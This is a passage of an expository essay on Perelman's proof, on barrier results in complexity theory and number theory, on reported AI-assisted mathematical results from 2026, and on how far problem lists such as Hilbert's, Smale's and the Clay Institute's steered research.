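*Notes on Perelman's papers*, by Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, explains that the first preprint proves geometrisation for every space that has a metric from which the flow runs for ever without a singularity. Hamilton had proved this only by also assuming that the curvature falls at least as fast as 1/*t*.

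Perelman dealt with singularities in his second preprint, in March 2003. He showed that a region of very high curvature looks like a neck, a neck with a cap or a small closed piece that is about to vanish, so one can cut the necks, as Hamilton had intended. Each such operation, called a surgery, removes at least a certain amount of volume, so only finitely many can occur in any finite time. Over time, some pieces vanish, and the rest divide into thick parts with hyperbolic geometry and thin parts built from the other geometries.

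The third preprint offers a shorter route to Poincaré's conjecture. Perelman considered certain families of loops and the area of the discs needed to fill them. If every loop in the original space can shrink to a point, this area falls so fast that it would eventually become negative, which is impossible, so the whole space must vanish in finite time. Reversing the surgeries shows that the original space consists of simple pieces joined by necks. Since all its loops shrink, every piece must be a sphere, and spheres joined in this way form another sphere.

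### What a proof of Poincaré's conjecture alone would have given

A proof of Poincaré's conjecture that worked only for spaces in which every loop shrinks would have ruled out false spheres. It would not have shown whether every space with finitely many kinds of loop has spherical geometry, or helped determine which spaces are hyperbolic, and Agol would have lacked the starting point for many of the spaces in his theorem. Perelman's method provided all of this because the flow works on any closed three-dimensional space.

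Thurston's influence on Perelman's proof is harder to judge. Perelman's tools came from Hamilton's work on differential equations, and the short route in his third preprint does not need Thurston's theorem about Haken manifolds or any hyperbolic geometry. Thurston's conjecture probably helped mainly by describing what Ricci flow should produce in the long run, which made it worth studying on spaces that are not spheres.

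### Checking the proof and the prize

Perelman's preprints were very condensed, at fewer than 70 pages in total. Several groups worked out the details, and John Morgan and Gang Tian needed a book of more than 500 pages to do so, according to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded Perelman the first of its prizes in March 2010. He turned it down, saying that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. He had already declined a Fields Medal in 2006.

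Lean proofs followed in September 2026. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Chow and colleagues, 2026) follows the route through surgery and vanishing in finite time. A day later, FrenzyMath announced a proof based mainly on Morgan and Tian's book. Mathematicians and AI agents had completed most of it within half a month. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a collaboration can work. Mathematicians wrote a plan of the proof and exact statements of intermediate results, so that agents could work on different parts at the same time and people could see where work was stuck.

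## Theorems that rule out whole strategies of proof

Topologists could see why Smale's proof of the Poincaré conjecture in higher dimensions fails in three dimensions, but they had no theorem ruling out every similar proof. Mathematicians do have such theorems for some other problems. These theorems, called barrier results, show that a whole class of proof methods cannot settle a given problem.

A barrier result shows that a problem cannot be solved by a proof that relies only on certain facts. It leaves the problem open, so it is much weaker than a proof that the problem is unsolvable. Matiyasevich's theorem, by contrast, shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Diophantine equation has integer solutions, and Gödel and Cohen showed that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. To establish a barrier, mathematicians usually look for a variant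 of the problem in which the same facts are true but the desired conclusion is false. A proof from those facts alone would also prove the false conclusion for the variant, so no such proof can exist.

A long record of failure does not establish a barrier. Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that even if AI systems tried a problem for ten years without success, it would probably not be safe to assume that known techniques are insufficient, because the systems might have missed a connection between distant parts of mathematics.

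### P versus NP

The best-known barriers concern P versus NP, one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose we want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone names 300 users, we can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

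P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate, such as the list of 300 users, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether the two classes are equal.

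Finding a group of friends of a given size is an NP-complete problem, like tens of thousands of others. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists, but to prove this they would have to show that every possible fast algorithm fails.

Showing that something does not exist can be hard even in a single case. In 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the data could check its length. Proving that no shorter trip exists took another 14 months and about 85 years of computing time spread over many machines, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*.

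### Relativisation

Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem by supposing that one, *H*, exists and constructing a second program that runs *H* and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. The proof uses no facts about how *H* works. Arguments of this type, known as diagonalisation, also prove that algorithms can solve more problems when given more time.

Such arguments remain valid if every machine has access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that reports in one step whether a string belongs to some fixed set *A*. This is because a machine that runs another machine can pass the other machine's queries to the oracle. A proof relativises if it remains valid for every oracle. Pᴬ and NPᴬ are the versions of P and NP in which algorithms can use the oracle *A*.

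In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found an oracle *A* for which Pᴬ = NPᴬ and another oracle *B* for which Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ. A relativising proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ, which is false. A relativising proof that P = NP would also prove that Pᴮ = NPᴮ, which is false too.

They could choose *A* to be any problem that is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With this oracle, a fast algorithm can solve everything in PSPACE. Certificates don't extend this to any further problems, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can try them one after another and work out the oracle's answers itself. Pᴬ and NPᴬ therefore both equal PSPACE.

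To construct *B*, consider the problem of deciding, for a given *n*, whether *B* contains any string of *n* bits. (The input is *n* ones, so its length is *n*.) This problem is in NPᴮ, because such a string is a certificate that one query can check. The construction makes every polynomial-time machine give a wrong answer for some *n*:

1. List all the machines, and start with an empty *B*.
2. For the next machine, choose an *n* larger than the length of any string considered so far, and so large that the machine takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For a machine that takes *n*³ steps, *n* = 10 is large enough, because 10³ is 1,000 and there are 1,024 strings of 10 bits.
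3. Run the machine, answering its queries from *B* as it stands. If it answers yes, add no strings of length *n*, so the right answer is no.
4. If it answers no, add to *B* a string of length *n* that it did not query. There must be one, because it made fewer than 2ⁿ queries. The machine would behave exactly as before, but the right answer is now yes.

Some important theorems do not relativise. One is that PSPACE equals IP, which Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by Fortnow and others. IP is the class of problems in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a fast verifier of every yes answer by responding to random questions. IP contains BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve quickly, but Adam Bouland and colleagues recently constructed an oracle relative to which it does not (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). An oracle result therefore shows what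 certain methods cannot prove, and may be a poor guide to what is true without the oracle.

### Natural proofs

Researchers hoped to avoid the relativisation barrier by studying the inner workings of circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes one output bit from *n* input bits. Every problem in P has circuits whose size is at most a fixed power of *n*, so showing that some problem in NP needs larger circuits would prove that P ≠ NP.

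In the 1980s this approach worked for restricted circuits. For example, it showed that a small circuit with only a few layers of gates cannot decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Fixing most of the inputs in a suitable way always makes such a circuit's output constant, but the correct answer still changes when any remaining input is flipped.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed in 1994 that the known proofs all had a similar form. Each used a property of Boolean functions, perhaps without stating it, with three features:

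1. It is constructive. Given the table of a function's 2ⁿ values, an algorithm can determine whether the function has the property in time polynomial in the length of the table.
2. It is large. A random function has the property with probability at least 1/2^(*cn*) for some constant *c*.
3. It is useful. No function with the property has small circuits of the type in question.

In the example, a function has the property if no way of fixing all but about 2 log₂ *n* of its inputs makes it constant. An algorithm can check every case, because there are at most 3ⁿ ways to set each input to 0, set it to 1 or leave it free, and 3ⁿ is less than the square of 2ⁿ. A random function almost always has the property.

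Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural and showed that they probably cannot work against general polynomial-size circuits. Their argument uses pseudorandom functions from cryptography, which are easy to compute with a secret key but which no fast algorithm can distinguish from random functions without the key. Suppose someone had a natural property useful against all polynomial-size circuits, and consider pseudorandom functions with *n* input bits and a key of *n*² bits. Given an unknown function, one could write out its 2ⁿ values and test for the property. A random function has the property with probability at least 1/2^(*cn*), while a pseudorandom function never has it, because its circuits are small.

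The test would thus break the pseudorandom functions in a number of steps that is a fixed power of 2ⁿ. If *n* is 20, the table has about a million entries, while there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible keys. Cryptographers believe that breaking good pseudorandom functions takes far longer than such a test. (If the functions are less secure, the same argument works with a longer key, such as *n*¹⁰ bits.)

Unlike the relativisation barrier, this one depends on an unproved assumption. But anyone who hopes to prove that P ≠ NP would find the assumption hard to give up, because most people believe both for similar reasons. Diagonalisation avoids this barrier because it constructs one particular hard function and does not need a property that many random functions share.

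### Algebrisation

Shamir's theorem suggested a way past both barriers. Its proof uses arithmetisation, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "*x* and *y*" with *xy* and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*. The verifier can then evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1, which have no logical meaning but help to expose a false claim. Researchers proved several circuit lower bounds by combining arithmetisation with diagonalisation, and these proofs neither relativise nor are natural.

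In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this combination is not enough to settle P versus NP. They supplemented the oracle *A* with a low-degree polynomial *Ã* that agrees with *A* on strings of 0s and 1s but also gives values for other numbers. A result algebrises if it still holds when one of the two classes has access to *Ã* and the other only to *A*. Shamir's theorem and nearly all the other results obtained by arithmetisation algebrise.

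A proof that P ≠ NP cannot algebrise. If *A* is again complete for PSPACE, an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the values of a suitable *Ã* by adding up 2ⁿ terms. Every problem in NP with access to *Ã* is therefore in PSPACE, and so also in P with access to *A*.

A proof that P = NP cannot algebrise either, because a polynomial can hide a single string almost as well as an ordinary oracle. Suppose that a machine has queried *Ã* at fewer than 2ⁿ points and received 0 each time. A polynomial in *n* variables in which no variable has an exponent above 1 has 2ⁿ coefficients. Requiring it to be 0 at the queried points gives fewer than 2ⁿ linear equations, so some nonzero polynomial *p* satisfies them all, and *p* must be nonzero at some string *w* of 0s and 1s. Multiply *p* by a polynomial that is 0 at every other string of 0s and 1s but not at *w*, and scale the result so that its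 value at *w* is 1. The machine cannot distinguish this polynomial, which is nonzero at exactly one string of 0s and 1s, from the polynomial that is 0 everywhere.

### The parity problem

Number theory had a barrier decades before complexity theory did. A sieve estimates how many primes a set contains from how many of its members are divisible by 2, 3, 5 and so on. In the 1940s Atle Selberg found that this information is not enough to distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number.

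To see why, we can divide the numbers up to *x* into an even set and an odd set, according to how many prime factors each number has, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). For any *d* that is not too large, each set contains about *x*/(2*d*) multiples of *d*. A sieve that uses only these counts must therefore give the same bounds on the number of primes in both sets. Since the even set contains no primes, the sieve cannot prove that the odd set contains any, even though it contains every prime up to *x*.

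Chen Jingrun's theorem of 1973 comes about as close to solving Goldbach's problem as such methods allow. It states that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. The parity problem also limits the work on gaps between primes that followed Zhang's theorem. Under a strong unproved conjecture, those methods show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 6, but they cannot lower that bound to 2.

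In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec got round the parity problem for numbers of the form *a*² + *b*⁴, and proved that infinitely many of them are prime. Examples are 17 = 1² + 2⁴ and 97 = 9² + 2⁴. They supplied information that an ordinary sieve lacks. For products *mn* that have this form, they attached signs to *m* and *n* and showed that the resulting sums largely cancel, whatever the signs. In Selberg's even set there is no such cancellation. If each number gets the sign + when it has an even number of prime factors and − when it has an odd number, the signs of *m* and *n* always multiply to + there. To prove the cancellation, they used the factorisation

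*a*² + *b*⁴ = (*a* + *b*²*i*)(*a* − *b*²*i*).

### Tao's averaged Navier–Stokes equation

With suitable units, the Navier–Stokes equations for the velocity *u* of a fluid have the form

∂*u*/∂*t* = Δ*u* + *B*(*u*, *u*).

The term Δ*u* represents viscosity, which smooths the flow, and *B* describes how the fluid's own motion and pressure carry it along. The integral of *u*·*B*(*u*, *u*) over all space is 0, so *B* moves energy around without creating any, while viscosity steadily removes it. Many attempts to prove that the flow always stays smooth used only this energy law and standard bounds on the size of *B*.

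In 2014 Terence Tao replaced *B* with an average of rotated, rescaled and filtered copies of it. He chose the average so that the energy law still holds, and the new term satisfies the same standard estimates. He then found a smooth starting state from which the solution becomes infinite in finite time. Any proof of smoothness for the real equations must therefore use more than the energy law and those estimates.

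A rough calculation shows why the energy law permits this. If a fixed amount of energy is concentrated in a region of width ℓ, the speed there is proportional to ℓ^(−3/2), so the fluid crosses the region in a time proportional to ℓ^(5/2). Viscosity takes a time proportional to ℓ², which is much longer when ℓ is small. If the energy can pass to a region half as wide in about the crossing time, each step takes about 18 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. But the energy could spread over many scales at once, which would give viscosity time to dissipate it. Tao prevented this by designing his average like an electronic circuit that holds the energy at one scale and then releases nearly all of it to the next.

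Tao's theorem left open whether the real equations behave this way. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* describes a November 2026 proof of blow-up by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. If the proof is correct, smoothness could not have been proved whatever the barrier rules out, because it is false.

### How barriers changed research

Some researchers used the barriers as design requirements. In 2011 Ryan Williams proved that polynomial-size ACC circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, a much larger class than NP in which certificates can be exponentially long. ACC circuits have a fixed number of layers and may contain gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is a multiple of some fixed number, such as 6.

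Williams assumed that NEXP had small ACC circuits and derived a contradiction. Under this assumption, a small circuit could describe each long certificate. An algorithm could then guess the small circuit and check the certificate by testing whether a related circuit ever outputs 1. Williams found a way to do this test slightly faster than trying all inputs. For any problem whose certificates take about 2ⁿ steps to check, they could then be checked in slightly fewer steps, but diagonalisation shows that this is impossible for some of these problems. The proof avoids relativisation by using the structure of ACC circuits, and it avoids the natural proofs barrier because the hard problem comes from diagonalisation.

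Geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed in 2001, looks for properties that almost no random function has. It begins with the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Replacing *b* with −*b* turns this permanent into a determinant. The permanent of a larger matrix can also be written as a determinant, but only of a bigger matrix. Mulmuley and Sohoni wanted to prove that the size of this bigger matrix must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the original. They planned to do so by finding patterns of symmetry that occur for the permanent but not for the determinant. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that the simplest patterns of this kind cannot give such a bound.

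Barriers also provide a quick test for wrong proofs. If a proposed proof that P ≠ NP would also work with any oracle, it must contain an error, even if nobody has found it. Experts used similar reasoning in August 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar circulated a long manuscript claiming to prove that P ≠ NP. They objected, among other things, that his argument also seemed to show that certain easy problems are hard.

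Work on circuit lower bounds advanced quickly in the 1980s and slowly in the 1990s, but the slowdown began before Razborov and Rudich's paper. By 1987 researchers could prove lower bounds for circuits with gates that test whether the number of 1s in their input is a multiple of a given prime, yet nobody could do the same for multiples of 6 until Williams. Michael Sipser, who spent years on P versus NP in the 1980s, said "There's no road map" in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). The barriers probably explained this difficulty more than they caused it, though complexity theorists sometimes blame them for discouraging work on lower bounds. They also led some researchers to meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine how hard a problem is.

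### Lower bounds in late 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but AI systems had changed much of the surrounding field. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that exponential time is needed to solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about satisfying a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. An algorithm that ran in time 2^(*n*/log *n*) would refute the hypothesis, but this running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result is compatible with P ≠ NP.

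Daniel Lokshtanov estimated that the refutation could affect about 50 of his papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. He also found that the statement checked in Lean is correct, though its bound is somewhat weaker. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation had appeared by 28 November.

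On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. This is a toy problem for P versus NP that replaces Boolean circuits with algebraic circuits, which build polynomials by addition and multiplication. The determinant has polynomial-size algebraic circuits, and Valiant's conjecture is equivalent to the claim that the permanent does not. Anthropic's paper gives a lower bound of

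2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

for the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix, where *c* is a positive constant. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, this would be *n*¹⁰ for *n* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and *n*¹⁰⁰ for *n* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

Anthropic's proof passed three independent proof checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's warning that no human mathematician had checked it. The proof also settles the question about the determinant and the permanent that geometric complexity theory first targeted, but uses essentially none of that theory's methods. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compared the two proofs with the known barriers. Both end with a diagonalisation, which he thinks should let them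 avoid the natural proofs barrier. He could not yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativisation.

Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) why the result does not carry over to Boolean circuits, which may be much more powerful than algebraic ones. For example, one can test whether an algebraic circuit computes the zero polynomial by plugging in random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial rarely evaluates to 0. The corresponding problem for Boolean circuits, deciding whether one ever outputs 1, is NP-complete even for very simple circuits.

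On 24 November OpenAI claimed that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices requires at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which would match the exponent of an algorithm it had released in October. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers only circuits without division. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected a lower bound with any exponent above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

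Fortnow disagrees and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Varun Kanade of Oxford takes a position between the two in РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. He thinks that the algebraic result may bring a solution closer, but that a solution will probably take new approaches. Fortnow's technical point is sound, since none of the new lower bounds applies to general Boolean circuits, but it is weaker support for a forecast about his lifetime. In January his co-blogger Gasarch thought a proof of another famous conjecture in the field, the unique games conjecture, was 10 to 20 years away, and OpenAI released one in October.

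## How far the lists of Hilbert, Smale and the Clay Institute steered research

P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem are on both Stephen Smale's list of 1998 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of 2000. Mathematicians have worked hard on all four, but the problems were famous before either list appeared, so it is not obvious that the lists made a difference.

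### Three designs

Hilbert chose his problems himself, with advice from two friends. He stated some exactly and others very loosely. Grattan-Guinness thinks Hilbert planned the lecture as a reply to Henri Poincaré's paper for the 1897 congress, which stressed the importance of applied mathematics. Otto Blumenthal, a former student of Hilbert's, later wrote that rather few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research.

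On behalf of the International Mathematical Union, Vladimir Arnold asked several mathematicians, including Smale, to describe great problems for the next century. Smale (1998) answered with 18 problems in *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century* and gave three criteria for choosing them. He wanted each problem to have a simple statement, preferably as a precise yes-or-no question, and he wanted to have struggled with it himself. He also had to believe that the question, its solution, partial results or even failed attempts would be very important for mathematics. The second criterion limited the list to fields he knew, as Shipman (1998) noted in *Smale's list of mathematical problems for the next century*. Six of the 18 problems concern dynamical systems, one of Smale's specialities.

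The Clay Institute's scientific advisory board chose the seven problems after consulting experts around the world, looking for "important classic questions" that had long resisted solution. Experts then wrote an official description of each problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* gives four purposes for the prizes. Only one concerns steering research, which is to emphasise the importance of working on the deepest problems. The others are to record some of the hardest problems of the time, to show the public that mathematics still has a frontier, and to recognise historic achievements.

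### The Clay rules

The current rules date from 2018. According to Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution can win only if it meets four conditions:

1. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, has published it.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
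4. It answers the questions in the official description.

The institute can then appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the solution. It does not accept submissions, because it expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable". A paper cannot win by substituting closely related questions for the problem itself. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, the institute treats an answer in either direction the same way. For the other problems, a counterexample can win the prize if it effectively resolves the problem. If the problem survives once a special case is excluded, the counterexample's author may get a smaller award. The institute can also share a prize with someone whose earlier work was crucial.

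These rules are a poor fit for Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The institute may relax its requirements for where a solution is published if experts advise that the published solution is probably correct, but the rules make no exception to the two-year wait. Even a paper published in December 2026 could not win the prize before December 2028.

TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* (2026) counts one prize problem that people solved in 26 years (Poincaré's) and two that AI systems will have solved in three months if the claims about the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes hold up. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* adds that people have not verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence. This leaves P versus NP and three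 others:

- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture relates the rank of an elliptic curve to its point counts. Let *N*ₚ be the number of points modulo *p*, and multiply the ratios *N*ₚ/*p* for all primes up to *X*. Early computer calculations suggested that the product grows like (log *X*)ʳ, where *r* is the rank. The official version uses a function built from the same counts.
- The Hodge conjecture concerns the set of solutions of a system of polynomial equations, and predicts which features of its topology come from further polynomial equations. Mathematicians have proved it when the solution set has dimension less than four.
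- The Yang–Mills problem requires a "mass gap" as well as an interacting quantum field theory in four dimensions. This means that the lightest particle must have a positive mass.

### What became of Smale's problems

The table combines results from earlier sections with a 2024 copy of the Chinese Wikipedia's list, so the fourth row may be out of date.

| Status | Smale's problems |
|---|---|
| Settled | 1 (Riemann), 2 (Poincaré), 14 (Lorenz attractor), 16 (Jacobian conjecture), 17 (polynomial systems) |
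| Settled in part | 6 (relative equilibria of orbiting bodies), 10, 11 and 12 (dynamical systems) |
| Solution announced but not yet accepted | 15 (Navier–Stokes) |
| Unsolved in 2024 | 3 (P versus NP), 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13 |
| No definite end point | 18 (the limits of intelligence) |

Smale also mentioned, in his fifth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a rational solution. Burungale's November 2026 proof appears to answer it.

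### The Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a very simple model of air circulation:

*x*′ = −10*x* + 10*y*
*y*′ = 28*x* − *y* − *xz*
*z*′ = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

In Lorenz's computer calculations, solutions circled one point and then another, switching between them with no apparent pattern. Most approached the same intricate set, now called the Lorenz attractor. But computers round numbers, and in a chaotic system these small errors grow exponentially, so the calculations could not rule out that the true solutions eventually repeat.

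In the 1970s mathematicians built a geometric model that behaves similarly to Lorenz's equations, and proved that it is chaotic. The model uses a return map, which takes each point where a solution crosses a certain plane to the next point where it crosses in the same direction. The map stretches a region of the plane in one direction, squeezes it in another, and cuts it along a line. Smale's fourteenth problem is to determine whether Lorenz's equations have the same dynamics as the model.

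Warwick Tucker proved soon afterwards, in his doctoral work at Uppsala, that they do. He used interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces a number such as 1/3 with an interval such as 0.333 to 0.334, and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The true value therefore cannot escape from the interval. Tucker covered a region of the plane *z* = 27 with small rectangles, and had the computer enclose every solution that starts in each rectangle until it returned to the plane. When an enclosure grew too large, the program split it. The results established three facts:

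1. All the solutions return to the region, apart from those on the cutting line, which run into the origin.
2. Each rectangle has a narrow range of directions, and the return map sends these directions into the corresponding ranges where it lands.
3. Over repeated returns, the map stretches lengths in these directions exponentially.

Known theory then implies that the attractor is chaotic in the way the model predicts. Once the computer has checked one return from every rectangle, the theory covers all later returns, so Tucker did not need to compute any solution over a long time.

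Solutions that pass close to the origin were difficult to handle because they slow down there and can take arbitrarily long to leave. Tucker changed the coordinates in a small cube around the origin to make the equations almost linear. He then calculated where solutions leave the cube and proved a bound on the error.

Smale had hoped for a step towards foundations for applied chaos. Before Tucker, mathematicians had found chaos in the equations of physics and engineering mainly as "horseshoes", complicated sets of solutions that a typical solution might never approach. Tucker's result is about the attractor, the set that typical solutions approach.

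### Solving systems of polynomial equations

Smale's seventeenth problem is to find a single algorithm that approximates a solution of *n* polynomial equations in *n* complex unknowns. Its average running time must be at most a fixed power of *N*, the number of coefficients. Smale required only one solution. Listing them all could take far too long, since *n* quadratic equations typically have 2ⁿ solutions. He allowed an approximation because no general formula using radicals exists even for a single fifth-degree equation.

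Newton's method quickly improves a good approximation. For *x*² = 2, it replaces *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1.5, this gives 1.4167 and then 1.414216, with about twice as many correct digits each time. To get a good approximation, one can start from an easier system with a known solution and gradually change it into the one to be solved. For example, one could start from *x*² = 1 and raise the right-hand side to 2 in small increments, correcting *x* with a Newton step after each one. The increments have to be very small if the path passes near a system in which two solutions merge, so the choice of starting system is crucial.

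By 1994 Michael Shub and Smale had proved that good starting systems exist, but their algorithm was different for each combination of degrees. Carlos Beltrán and Luis Miguel Pardo then showed that a random starting system works well on average. Because a starting system needs a known solution, they picked random linear equations, which are easy to solve, and added random higher-degree terms that change neither the value nor the slope at the solution.

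Smale had probably wanted an algorithm without random choices, and Peter Bürgisser and Felipe Cucker came close to a polynomial-time one in 2011. Their algorithm starts from a fixed system similar to *xᵢ*^*dᵢ* = 1, whose solutions are known, when the degrees are low, and uses an older method when they are high. Its running time is at most about *N* to the power of a constant times log log *N*. This is not quite polynomial because the exponent grows with *N*, but it grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, log log *N* rises only from 4 to 5 as *N* goes from 65,536 to about 4 billion.

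Pierre Lairez closed this last gap with an algorithm that takes its random choices from the input. If the coefficients are random, their later digits are almost independent of their leading digits, so he used the later digits to choose the starting system. This fully solved the problem, which had asked about the average running time over random inputs, though some particular systems may still take much longer.

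### The Jacobian conjecture

Smale's sixteenth problem is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps from *n*-dimensional complex space to itself whose coordinates are polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its derivatives, is nonzero wherever the map is locally reversible. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. Several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, published wrong proofs, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* (2026).

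In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample that Claude had found. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman confirmed the counterexample. The counterexample did not settle the case of two variables.

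The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". This is a little harsh, because the counterexample saves people from trying to prove a false statement. But a reader can check its formula without learning why the conjecture fails. A tally of Smale's list still counts this problem the same as those solved by Tucker and Lairez, who produced methods that others can use.

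### Fields that grew without Hilbert's list

It is hard to know what mathematicians would have worked on without Hilbert's lecture, but one can look at fields for which he set no problem. Grattan-Guinness names matrix theory, mathematical statistics and functional analysis, which treats functions as points of a space. He excuses these omissions because the fields were not yet well established. He is more critical of Hilbert for omitting electromagnetism, which a Göttingen colleague had surveyed in 1899. Hilbert also had trouble reading Italian and largely overlooked the Italian geometers.

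Henri Lebesgue created modern measure theory in 1902 to solve problems about integrals, not one of Hilbert's problems. Poincaré had founded modern topology in the 1890s, before Hilbert posed his problems. Grattan-Guinness counts topology as covered by Hilbert's list because the sixteenth problem includes a question about the topology of curves, but the conjecture Poincaré raised in 1904 influenced the subject much more. Hilbert's fourteenth and fifteenth problems belong partly to algebraic geometry, but Weil's conjectures of 1949 probably changed that field more.

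Some of the omitted fields later helped to solve listed problems. Kolmogorov needed measure theory for his axioms of probability, and von Neumann's axioms of quantum mechanics use a central idea of functional analysis. In these cases general progress in mathematics led to the solution of a listed problem, rather than the other way round.

The choice of problems also makes the lists look more influential than they were. The Riemann hypothesis was 41 years old when Hilbert listed it, and the Clay board looked for classic problems. Mathematicians would surely have worked on such problems without the lists. Fermat's Last Theorem, which was not one of Hilbert's numbered problems, led to methods at least as useful as those from most of the numbered ones.

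### Prestige and obscure problems

The best evidence that a list has influence comes from problems that were not prominent before they were listed. A good example is Hilbert's tenth problem, which he covered in only a few lines. Julia Robinson later recalled wishing every year, as she blew out her birthday candles, that someone would solve it. But she had come to it through a question from the logician Alfred Tarski about powers of 2, so the list was not the only influence.

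Solving one of Hilbert's problems also brought prestige. Hermann Weyl said it put a mathematician in the "honors class". The historian Jeremy Gray told the Simons Foundation that this prestige came partly from Hilbert and Göttingen, "not just the problems". In 1974 the American Mathematical Society held a symposium on mathematics arising from the list. But Poincaré never explicitly worked on any of the problems, and did not mention them in his own 1908 survey of the future of mathematics.

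Smale's list carries some prestige too. Tucker put "Smale's 14th problem" in the title of his paper, and Beltrán and Pardo named the 17th in theirs. But Beltrán and Pardo were extending work by Smale and Shub, and Cucker, who also worked on the 17th, had written a book with Smale, so they might well have solved the problem without a list.

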